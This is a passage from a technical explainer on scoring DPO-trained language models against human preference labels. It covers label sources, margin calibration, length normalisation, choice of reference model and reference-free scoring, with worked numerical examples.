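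Carelessness can also affect all pairs equally or some more than others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of it. In one, an inattentive rater labels at random, so inattention 20% of the time reverses 10% of otherwise correct labels, whatever the pair. In the other, inattention multiplies the reward difference by a factor between 0 and 1 before the sigmoid is applied. With a factor of 0.5, the chance of choosing the better answer falls from 95% to 82% when the reward difference is 3, and from 73% to 62% when it is 1.

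### Who or what made the labels

Some datasets described as human preferences contain no direct human comparisons. The descriptions below come mostly from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | What determined the label |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | A single crowdworker |
| AlpacaFarm validation set | Four people per pair |
| MultiPref | Four people per pair |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five people, each scoring both answers from 1 to 5 |
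| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit votes, where the preferred reply has more upvotes despite appearing later |
| StackExchange Preferences | Upvotes and whether the answer was selected |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
| RewardBench | Built-in differences, such as correct and buggy code, with human checks |

A score on UltraFeedback measures agreement with GPT-4. A model's labels may be more consistent than a crowd's, but its errors are more likely to be systematic. If the policy learned from text by the labeling model or a similar one, it may share the labeling model's biases, which would raise the score without improving agreement with people. The error formula can't correct for this, because it assumes that the label errors are independent of the policy's errors.

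Upvotes are human judgments, but they also reflect who saw a reply and how funny it was. Chen and colleagues also use a fully synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise. Most of their models had a length-normalised ranking accuracy above 90% on it, compared with about 52% on HH-RLHF. A figure for "agreement with preferences" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the dataset.

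### What the size of a margin adds

The agreement score treats a pair that splits raters 55 to 45 the same as one that splits them 95 to 5. Where several people rated each pair, an evaluator can instead multiply the reference-normalised margin by β, take the sigmoid, and compare the result with α, the share of raters who preferred the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues show that the two are equal if raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and DPO training reaches its optimum. For α = 0.75, the scaled margin should then be log 3, about 1.1.

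The size of the margin depends on β, which the developer chooses. With β = 0.1 the same share of raters corresponds to a margin of 11 nats, and with β = 0.01 to 110, so a margin of 11 nats does not indicate a fixed strength of preference. Raw margins have no β unless the evaluator supplies one. Evaluators usually fit a single positive constant on separate labelled pairs, choosing the value that makes those labels most probable. Scaling the margins by this constant does not change the agreement score.

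The share of a few raters who prefer an answer is a rough estimate of the population's share. If 75% of the population prefers an answer, four raters will all choose it 32% of the time. Evaluators therefore check calibration over groups of pairs. A calibrated scorer is right on 70% of the pairs where it gives its favoured answer a probability of 70%. In an invented example, 1,000 pairs fall into three groups by the probability the policy gives its favoured answer.

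| Average predicted probability | Pairs | Labels that agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 54% | 1 point |
| 75% | 400 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 75% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of pairs, is 8.4 points here. Halving β would reduce it to about 2.5 points and leave the agreement score at 62.6%. Calibration alone doesn't make a scorer useful, because one that assigned 50% to every pair would be perfectly calibrated on pairs in random order.

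If the code always puts the preferred answer first, every label is the same and the check is meaningless. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this by ordering the two answers independently of the label, for example by hashing them. It also defines a graded agreement score for each pair, from −1 for confident contradiction of the label to +1 for confident agreement. The calibration code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* excludes the upper edge of each bin, so it drops probabilities of exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to 1 once the scaled margin exceeds about 17, so the check omits the most confident predictions.

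Published calibration results mostly concern explicit reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about log-probability margins. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper suggests that confidence follows correctness less closely in the last two categories because one small error can ruin an answer.

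A reward model can be calibrated against correct answers without being calibrated against divided opinion. Zhang and colleagues tested a large reward model, Skywork, on MultiPref. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of 84% on pairs with a clear human preference and 76% on pairs that most raters called a tie. The reward models they trained themselves also gave similar gaps to contested and agreed pairs, even when trained on every individual rating. A large margin is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

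Ratings of preference strength contain some of the missing information. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by withholding one rater's judgment at a time and keeping the cases where the others agreed on the better answer. The withheld rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The result applies only to these unanimous cases, and it can't show whether a strong rating reflects a large difference in quality or unusually little noise in the judgments, because preference labels depend only on the ratio of the two.

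The standard Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) addresses this by adjusting the required margin for each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) compared several signals of preference strength for training reward models on MultiPref. Using agreement between raters raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3 percentage points over standard training, and matched standard training's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear also helped, but their response times did not.

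*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents disagreement with several reward functions instead of a single margin. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer, about 60% of the functions should rank it first. Using one function per annotator would be impractical, but the paper proves that a smaller set is enough. The size of that set depends on the calibration error allowed, not on the number of annotators.

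## Correcting for the length of the answers

Summed log-probabilities are generally higher for short answers, while human raters tend to prefer long ones. A raw margin can therefore disagree with the labels because of length alone. The usual remedy is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes the bias toward short answers but introduces other length effects.

### The length part of the raw margin

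Extra tokens make an answer less probable, however good they are. At a surprisal (minus the log-probability) of 1.15 nats per token, each extra token divides the answer's probability by about three, and 40 of them divide it by about 10²⁰.

The raw margin splits exactly into a part due to length and a part due to surprisal per token:

raw margin = −(mean surprisal × length difference) − (mean length × surprisal difference)

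Here "surprisal" is an answer's average surprisal per token, "mean" is the average of the two answers' values, and each difference is the preferred answer's value minus the dispreferred one's. In the invented pair from the four margins above, the preferred answer has 120 tokens at 1.10 nats each, and the dispreferred one has 80 tokens at 1.20. The length part is −1.15 × 40 = −46, and the per-token part is −100 × (−0.10) = +10. They add up to the raw margin of −36.

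The per-token part equals the length-normalised margin times the mean length, so it always has the same sign as that margin. In this pair, the length part is more than four times as large as the per-token part and determines the sign of the raw margin. The raw margin would be positive only if the preferred answer's surprisal fell below 0.80 nats per token, a third less than the other answer's.

The split depends on which answer's per-token rate is applied to the 40 extra tokens. The dispreferred answer's rate gives −48 for length and +12 for the remainder, while the preferred answer's rate gives −44 and +8. Taking the midpoint treats both answers alike, and the length part is the larger one in all three versions.

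Small per-token differences also add up over a long answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that response probabilities fall exponentially with length, so their ratios are sensitive to differences in length and to slight changes per token. Raising the log-probability by 0.01 nats per token adds 3 nats over 300 tokens, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 20.

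### Raters often prefer the longer answer

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the preferred answers are slightly longer in two widely used datasets, by about 5% on average in HH-RLHF and 8% in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The medians differ by 12% and 6%, respectively. These figures don't show how often the longer answer is preferred, which is what matters for an agreement score.

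Models trained on labels that favour longer answers can exaggerate that preference. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an explicit reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found a strong correlation between reward and length. The preference isn't universal, though. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that length differences in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, are close to balanced.

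People's preference for long answers can push ranking accuracy below chance. Suppose that people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and that the raw margin favours the shorter answer in 90% of pairs, whichever one people preferred. The policy then agrees with the label on 10% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 90% of the rest, so its ranking accuracy is 6% + 36% = 42%. Random label errors can't explain a result below 50%. The per-token part of the margin may still carry information about quality, but too little to change the sign of most margins.

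Researchers disagree about whether raters are wrong to prefer longer answers. *Loose lips sink ships* treats the correlation between length and preference as contrary to what people intend, because length alone shouldn't determine helpfulness. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves the question open, noting that a thorough explanation usually takes more words than a vague one and that users sometimes ask for detail. If length partly reflects quality, a correction that removes the entire effect of length also removes some of the quality the raters were judging.

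### Averaging over tokens

Meng and colleagues give two reasons why SimPO, their training method, averages log-probabilities over tokens. One is that with a summed score, when the preferred answer is longer, the model has to inflate the probability of long text until that answer scores higher than the shorter one. This increases the risk of degenerate output. In the worked pair, training would have to close a gap of 36 nats.

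Their other reason is that the average is close to the quantity that guides generation. It is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising, and to rank the options in multiple-choice tests. This argument is weaker for ordinary chatbot use. In Meng and colleagues' evaluations, the models generated answers by random sampling or by taking the most probable token at each step, and neither method ranks finished answers by their average.

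Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, also consider SimPO's justification incomplete. They approximate the reference model by a uniform distribution, citing an earlier result that the resulting loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference. This approximation gives the raw margin rather than an averaged one, and they justify the averaging by repeating the argument about generation.

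The experimental evidence for averaging is stronger. Meng and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral-7B, each with and without the division by length. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a baseline's, and used a win rate adjusted for answer length. Removing the division lowered this win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% for one version and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the other, below DPO's 15.1% and 26.8%. The models trained without the division wrote long, repetitive text.

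Training on a score that favours short answers produces long ones because the loss depends on what the model still has to learn. The loss is small when the preferred answer is shorter, since its length already gives it the higher score, but when the preferred answer is longer, the loss stays large until the model has raised the probability of many of its tokens. Measurements on UltraFeedback's training pairs fit this account. After training without dividing by length, the preferred answer had the lower log-probability per token when it was the shorter of the two, whereas full SimPO gave it the higher value at every length difference.

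Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out responses. It was 0.82 for the model trained without dividing by length, 0.59 for a DPO model and 0.34 for SimPO. The model before preference training had a correlation similar to SimPO's. All of these correlations are positive, so longer responses tended to have higher log-probabilities per token. Averaging therefore replaces a strong advantage for short answers with a weaker one for long answers.

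One possible cause is that the start of an answer is harder to predict than the rest. Suppose the choice of topic and approach adds 20 nats of surprisal to an answer, and each token adds 1 nat. A 100-token answer would then average 1.20 nats per token and a 300-token answer 1.07, even if they were equally good.

On a dataset whose raters prefer long answers, a policy with a correlation of 0.59 could have a higher length-normalised ranking accuracy than one with 0.34, even if it is no better at ranking answers by quality. The evidence for this is indirect, because the correlations are across responses rather than between the two answers in a pair. They are also a poor guide to how much a model writes. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's, despite its lower correlation.

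### Problems with the average

The exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. These means don't add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they aren't the probabilities that the model gives those answers. Suppose a model writes ten tokens and chooses each by a fair coin toss. Each of the 1,024 possible answers has a geometric mean of 0.5, for a total of 512. This is the difficulty behind Chen and colleagues' remark that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

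Averaging also rewards predictable filler. Adding text raises an answer's average log-probability whenever the new text has lower average surprisal than the existing text. If the dispreferred answer in the worked pair ended with 80 more tokens of stock phrases at 0.2 nats each, its log-probability would fall from −96 to −112, but its average would rise from −1.20 to −0.70. The length-normalised margin would change from +0.10 to −0.40, so the padding would turn agreement with the label into disagreement. The raw margin has the opposite problem, because any added text lowers an answer's log-probability, even if it is useful detail.

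A single decisive error counts for less in a long answer. A wrong number with a surprisal of 8 nats adds 0.4 to the average surprisal of a 20-token answer but only 0.02 to that of a 400-token answer. If the other 399 tokens in the long answer have a surprisal of 1 nat each, its average is about 1.02, so it would score better than a correct 100-token answer with an average of 1.05.

Summed margins have a related weakness. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies structured records in which the preferred and rejected versions differ only in a few labels. It shows that DPO can spread its training signal over brackets and field names, and that the total margin can rise while some of the correct labels become less probable. This analysis concerns training with summed log-ratios, so it supports the point about averages only by analogy. When both answers have the same length, averaging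 shrinks the effect of an error but can't change which one scores higher.

Averaging has also made a trained model worse. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. Adding length normalisation significantly lowered its results on two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, even with a larger β to compensate for the smaller margins. According to the paper, the normalised objective maximises the average reward per token at the expense of the total. This need not contradict the SimPO experiment. SimPO has no reference model, so without averaging every token contributes its full surprisal. The token-weighted method uses log-ratios to a reference, which are much smaller at the start of training, so there is less length bias for averaging to remove.

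### Length effects that remain after subtracting a reference

Subtracting a reference model's log-probability removes the surprisal that the policy and the reference have in common, but any difference between them still adds up over the tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of ordinary text by 0.02 nats per token, regardless of quality. A 300-token answer then gains 6 nats and a 100-token answer gains 2. The reference-normalised margin is +4 if the longer answer is preferred and −4 if the shorter one is, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

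The same kind of split applies here, with log-ratios in place of surprisals and plus signs in place of minus signs. In the worked pair, the preferred answer's log-ratio is 0.05 nats per token and the other's is 0.0125. The length part is the mean of these two values times the difference in length, 0.03125 × 40 = 1.25. The per-token part is the mean length times the difference between the two values, 100 × 0.0375 = 3.75. A quarter of the margin of +5 therefore comes from the difference in length.

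*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that summing log-ratios over tokens makes DPO overestimate the reward difference when the preferred answer is longer and underestimate it when the preferred answer is shorter. That holds if the log-ratio per token is positive on average. If training has lowered the probability of both answers, extra tokens reduce the longer answer's reward.

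The drift can be negative and large. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended length-normalised DPO training with log-ratios of about −14 nats per token on rejected answers, while those on preferred answers stayed near zero. If an evaluator scored that model with summed log-ratios, each extra token in a rejected answer would widen the margin by about 14 nats. The paper normalises by length because its 447 writing-style pairs would otherwise be "winnable on length alone".

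The size of the length effect also depends on where the answers come from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on Park and colleagues' experiments, reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data similar to the training data, but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* used implicit rewards to choose the winner and loser in new preference pairs, and the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. A length check on a standard preference dataset may therefore not reveal a bias that appears when the same reward ranks a model's own answers.

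### Penalties, sampling and rescaling

Park and colleagues add a length penalty to DPO. They subtract α for every token from the usual RLHF objective. Solving for the best policy and rearranging gives the reward that explains the raters' choices:

reward = β × log-ratio + α × length + a term that depends only on the prompt

The DPO loss then uses β times the reference-normalised margin plus α times the length difference. The added term penalises length during training, despite its positive sign. When the preferred answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from the pair than it would if the preferred answer were shorter. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the worked pair's reward difference rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted probability of the human choice rises from 62% to 71%.

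The log-ratios of a model trained this way are meant to leave out the raters' preference for longer answers, so reward accuracy computed from them alone will probably understate how well the full reward predicts the labels. Including the α term restores the prediction the model was trained to make. Evaluators should state whether a reported accuracy includes that term.

A model trained with ordinary DPO needs the opposite adjustment. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the implicit reward at scoring time. With a coefficient of 0.023, the average length difference between winners and losers changed from 1,031 characters to −21. In the worked pair, subtracting 0.01 per token would reduce the reward difference from 0.5 to 0.1, and any coefficient above 0.0125 would reverse its sign. An evaluator therefore has to choose the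 coefficient on separate pairs, because tuning it on the test pairs could inflate the score.

A length penalty doesn't guarantee that implicit reward is independent of length. Park and colleagues' penalised models wrote shorter answers than standard DPO models. Yet *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19–37% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

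Lu and colleagues equalise the lengths instead. Their method, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter answer, draws the same number at random from the longer one, and sums the log-ratios of the drawn tokens. In the worked pair it keeps 80 of the preferred answer's 120 tokens, so that answer's sum falls from 6 nats to an average of 4, and the margin averages 3. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens and multiplying by the pair's mean length, which gives the per-token part of the split, 3.75. They chose sampling for training because averaging discards the variation between tokens. In evaluation, however, sampling can change the sign of a small margin from one draw to the next.

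Khorasani and colleagues keep the per-token average and adjust β. They take the mean length of the two answers in each training pair, find the median of these means, and multiply the usual β of 0.05 by that median. The median is 364.5 tokens for HelpSteer3 and 272 for HelpSteer2, so β becomes 18.225 and 13.6. The summed and averaged versions give the same reward difference when both answers have the median length, but differ at other lengths. They describe the adjustment as a calibration of magnitude only. The table applies each method to the worked pair, with the penalty of 0.01 divided by β = 0.1 to convert it to nats.

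| Treatment of the log-ratios | Calculation | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 − 1 | +5 |
| Sum with a length penalty at scoring time | 5 − 0.1 × 40 | +1 |
| Random sample of 80 tokens from the longer answer | 4 − 1 | +3 on average |
| Average × mean length of the pair | 100 × 0.0375 | +3.75 |
| Average × median length in HelpSteer3 | 364.5 × 0.0375 | +13.7 |

The last two rows only rescale the plain per-token average, which leaves reward accuracy unchanged but makes published β values hard to compare. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses averaged log-ratios with β = 5, on the grounds that a summed margin partly reflects length rather than quality. That value is 50 times the common default for summed log-ratios.

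Length can also distort estimates of how uncertain a preference is. Khorasani and colleagues fit a scale for each prompt that is meant to be larger where judgments are noisier. They construct a case with two prompts whose answers have the same average length and identical per-token margins, but whose lengths vary more for one prompt. Fitting the scale to summed margins gives that prompt a larger value, while fitting it to per-token margins gives both prompts the same value. The proof covers only this idealised case, so it does not establish how common the distortion is.

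### Controls that leave the formula unchanged

The simplest control is a rule that always prefers the longer answer. The evaluator scores it on the same pairs and gives half credit when the lengths are equal. If the rule agrees with 58% of the labels and a policy with 60%, the policy's result is much less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. The two may still be right on different pairs, so the policy could contain information that length doesn't. Always preferring the shorter answer would score 42% here, and a raw margin dominated by length will approach that score.

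Splitting the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer shows how agreement depends on length. Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback this way, with 27,000 pairs in each part, to study DPO's rewards during training. In a hypothetical evaluation, people prefer the longer answer in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. The raw margin agrees with 35% of the labels in the first group and 85% in the second, so the overall score is 55%. Giving the groups equal weight raises it to 60%. Any rule that looks only at which answer is longer gets 50% under equal weighting, so the 10 points above 50% can't come from such a rule.

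Another control keeps only pairs of similar length, as *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* did with its ten-word bands. Even a small difference in length may distort raw margins. A 10-token difference at 1.15 nats per token contributes 11.5 nats, more than the whole per-token part of the worked pair. Reporting both raw and length-normalised scores is a useful check, because they should converge as the lengths get closer. Matching also discards data. If 150 of 1,000 pairs remain, the uncertainty of a 60% score grows from ±3 points to ±8, and the remaining pairs may differ from those discarded in topic or difficulty.

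Regression uses all the pairs. The evaluator puts the two answers in random order, calls them A and B, and fits a logistic regression on part of the data:

probability that people prefer A = sigmoid(b × margin + c × length difference)

Both differences are A minus B. The equation has no constant term because the answers are labeled A and B at random. Suppose the fit gives b = 0.05 per nat and c = 0.06 per token. With the preferred answer as A, the worked pair has log-odds of 0.05 × (−36) + 0.06 × 40 = 0.6, which is a 65% probability that people prefer A. The ratio c/b is 1.2, so the regression in effect adds 1.2 nats for each extra token, which changes the margin from −36 to +12. The regression estimates the size of this correction from the data instead of using a fixed rule such as division by length.

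To find out whether the margin adds anything, the evaluator compares this model's accuracy on held-out pairs with that of a regression on length alone. If the two are equal, the margin adds no agreement beyond what length predicts. The length coefficient can't distinguish a preference for length itself from a preference for content that takes more words to express. It also accounts only for effects proportional to the length difference, so a preference for moderate length would need another term. The evaluator should refit both coefficients for each policy and each source of answers, because the link between DPO's reward and length changed so much between preference data and the policy's own output.

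## Subtracting a reference model

Dividing by length corrects for one property of an answer. Subtracting a reference model's log-probability removes everything the policy and the reference have in common, such as the low probability of rare words, a shared style and part of the effect of length, and leaves the change from the reference to the policy. Under certain assumptions, β times this change is the reward that the policy was trained to maximise, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

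### From a penalised reward to a log-ratio

If r is the reward of an answer, the objective that RLHF maximises for one prompt is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets how heavily it counts against the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy as follows:

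1. Writing out the KL term turns the objective into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers.
2. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The quantity to minimise is the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals log[π / (π_ref × e^(r/β))].
3. The denominator in the square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a probability distribution, π* = π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z.
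4. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the minimum is at π = π*.

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference is β times the reference-normalised margin.

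In an invented case, a model can give only three answers to a prompt, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 73.9% | −0.20 |
| B | 1 | 9% | 20.1% | +0.80 |
| C | 2 | 1% | 6.1% | +1.80 |

Z is about 1.22, and adding its logarithm, 0.20, to the log-ratios recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Answer C has the highest reward but is still the least probable, and the optimal policy's raw margins rank all three answers in the opposite order to their rewards. A policy that always wrote C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of log 100, or 4.6.

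### When the margin is a difference in reward

The derivation assumes that β is positive, that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, and that training finds the exact optimum among all possible distributions, including those no real network could represent. Treating the result as the raters' reward also requires that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training fits those choices correctly.

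The log-ratio form doesn't limit which preferences a policy can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences, and lead to the same optimal policy, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Exactly one function in each family of such functions can be written as a log-ratio with no Z term. In the example, that function assigns rewards of −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80. The Z term also cancels when people rank several answers instead of two.

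The formula is easy to overinterpret because it applies to any two language models. If we call one the policy and the other the reference, and define the reward as β log(π/π_ref), then Z is 1 and the formula for π* returns the policy itself. Every model is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, and the margin is always a difference in some reward. Whether that reward resembles the raters' depends on how the policy was trained. If training stopped early or changed the model's style for unrelated reasons, the log-ratio includes those effects too.

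The derivation doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as well as to those trained with DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters the DPO loss through the reference model rather than through a separate penalty term.

### What the subtraction removes

In the worked pair, the policy's raw margin of −36 nats is the sum of the reference's raw margin, −41, and a change of +5. A rare technical term that lowers the log-probability by 9 nats under both models contributes to the −41 but not to the +5. The same is true of a phrase that has the same high probability under both models. Meng and colleagues suggest that the log-ratio can also offset length bias in this way, although the offset is incomplete.

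Subtraction can remove useful information as well. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability margin is 10 nats under the reference and 8 under the policy. The policy still makes that answer about 3,000 times as probable as the other, but the reference-normalised margin is −2 and counts as a failure. If a model had already learned before preference training to give correct code a higher probability than buggy code, that difference is in both models' log-probabilities and subtraction removes it.

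A base model has had no preference training, so there is no obvious earlier checkpoint to subtract. Subtracting the model from itself makes every margin zero, so this kind of score is useful for a base model only if the evaluator chooses a different model as the reference.

### Choosing the reference

The matching reference for a DPO model is the checkpoint whose log-probabilities were used in its training loss. This is usually the model that DPO training started from, but it need not be the model that generated the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the answers as the reference when they can. Anthropic's dialogue data came from an unknown model, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the data. An evaluator of the resulting DPO model should load that fine-tuned checkpoint,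 not the original Pythia.

If the starting checkpoint is unpublished, the base model is a common substitute. The examples in AI2's repository score two StableLM chat models against base models. The log-ratio then covers all the training since the base model, including any fine-tuning on example answers. Suppose the base model gives the worked pair log-probabilities of −150 and −116 nats, a raw margin of −34. The policy's margin relative to the base model is −36 + 34 = −2. Fine-tuning on example answers contributed −7 and preference training +5, so the margin is negative even though preference training, the effect the evaluator wanted to measure, raised it.

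A reference from a different model family can be much worse. Two separately trained models differ in ways unrelated to preference training. If they differ by 0.05 nats per token on only the preferred answer, the margin shifts by 6 nats over 120 tokens, which is more than the whole margin of +5. Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but different base model as the reference and found that accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They give no figures or model names for this test, so we can't tell from it how severe the error usually is.

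### Scoring without a reference

Lambert and colleagues found that some developers don't say which reference model they used. For example, the documentation of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models mentions DPO but doesn't name a reference. For such cases, Lambert and colleagues suggest comparing the policy's own probabilities, which is the raw margin, possibly with normalisation. They tested reference-free scoring on 14 models from RewardBench. Accuracy averaged over four sections was 70% to 82% with a reference and 60% to 67% without one. Every model lost accuracy, by 4.5 to 18 percentage points.

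The loss was concentrated in two sections. The averages below are unweighted means over the 14 models.

| Section | Average change without a reference (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and subtle differences) | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |

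The Reasoning pairs show that the reference isn't always needed. In many of the code pairs, the correct and buggy versions differ by only one or two tokens, so nearly everything a reference would remove already cancels between the two answers. The policy's own probabilities may also contain knowledge of correct code that subtraction would discard. By contrast, Safety pairs often compare a refusal with a full answer, and the two texts differ in almost every respect. Preference training may also have changed the model's tendency to refuse more than its knowledge of code.

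On Chat, the three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points without a reference, while the other 11 models all lost accuracy. With a reference, the Qwen models scored only 54–62% on this section, compared with over 90% for many other DPO models. A mismatch between the reference used for scoring and the one used in training could explain at most part of this pattern, because the same models lost 27 to 31 points on Chat Hard and Safety without a reference.

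Leaving out the reference can be a principled choice if the training objective had none. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, equal to β times the policy's entropy. Repeating the derivation without π_ref gives an optimal policy proportional to e^(r/β), so the difference in reward is β times the raw margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives SimPO's reference-free reward a theoretical basis.

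They then used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning for online training, in which the policy learns from answers it has just generated. Training was often unstable, and the policy often over-optimised, meaning that its score rose without its answers improving. The entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this, whereas methods with a KL penalty stayed stable. Meng and colleagues saw no such collapse in SimPO's offline training when it was properly tuned, though they warn that it could happen in principle. These results are about training without a reference model, and don't show that reference-free scores are wrong on a fixed set of pairs.

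A SimPO model should be scored by its own reward, the average log-probability per token, which makes its reward accuracy equal to its length-normalised ranking accuracy. For a DPO model, saving computation is a weak reason to drop the reference. Lambert and colleagues note that the two models can run one after the other, so they needn't fit in memory together. The reference's log-probabilities can also be stored and reused for every later checkpoint.

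### The same model without the prompt

A model can also serve as its own reference if the prompt is removed. The score of an answer a to a question q is then

log P(a | q) − log P(a)

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. A stock reply such as "It depends on the situation" is fairly likely after any question, so it scores low. The method needs no second model and works for base models.

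Askell and colleagues used this score for replies of very different lengths. They also compared scoring rules on TruthfulQA. The choice of rule had little effect on the trends but a large effect on absolute performance, so accuracies computed with different rules aren't comparable.

Subtracting each answer's log-probability without the prompt doesn't remove every effect of length. In the worked pair, the preferred answer has a log-probability of −132 nats with the prompt, and the dispreferred answer has −96. Suppose they have −190 and −135 without it. The prompt then raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 58 nats and the dispreferred answer's by 39, for a margin of +19. Per token, the gains are 0.483 and 0.488 nats, so the prompt helps the dispreferred answer slightly more. The margin is positive only because the preferred answer is 40 tokens longer. Those extra tokens lowered the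 raw margin but raise this one.

The score is also closer to a measure of relevance than of quality. By Bayes' rule, log P(a | q) − log P(a) equals log P(q | a) − log P(q), so the margin compares how probable each answer makes the question. Advice to rinse a wine stain in cold water and advice to wash it hot both make a question about wine stains much more probable. An answer that repeats the question would score even higher. With a chat model, P(a) also depends on how the evaluator handles the template, which normally includes a user turn. The evaluator can leave that turn empty, replace it with a neutral phrase or drop the template, and each option gives a different P(a).

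### Which order matters

A DPO model's implicit rewards and likelihoods often rank the same two answers differently. Meng and colleagues compared the two rankings on UltraFeedback pairs they used for DPO training. In almost half of the pairs where the preferred answer had the higher implicit reward, it had the lower average log-probability per token.

The paper also states that the likelihood order follows the reward order in only about 50% of training triples. This could be read as a share of all pairs instead of a share of the pairs with the correct reward order. If 800 of 1,000 pairs had the correct reward order, half of those would be 400 pairs with both orders correct, whereas half of all pairs would be 500.

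SimPO has no such mismatch because of how its reward is defined, so the lack of a mismatch doesn't show that SimPO ranks answers better. The result for DPO doesn't apply directly to raw log-probabilities, since the comparison used per-token averages.

The mismatch matters more to those who, like Chen and colleagues, think the policy's own ranking is the right one because users receive text sampled from the policy. Meng and colleagues also want the reward to match generation, but they equate generation with the average log-probability, whose meaning Chen and colleagues question. Lambert and colleagues compare log-ratios when they evaluate DPO models as reward models, as the derivation implies they should.

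The three-answer example supports using the log-ratio to recover rewards. Its policy solves the training problem perfectly, yet it would have a ranking accuracy of 0% and a reward accuracy of 100%. A low ranking accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that training failed. The reference model may have given the dispreferred answer a much higher probability, so that the KL penalty for reversing the order outweighed the gain in reward.

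How far this explanation holds depends on β. At the optimum, the reference-normalised margin is the log-odds that people prefer the answer, divided by β. In the worked pair, the margin must exceed 41 nats to reverse the order. With β = 0.1, this happens only if more than 98.4% of people prefer the answer, but with β = 0.01, just over 60% is enough. The optimum can therefore leave some pairs in the wrong order, but actual DPO models misorder many more.

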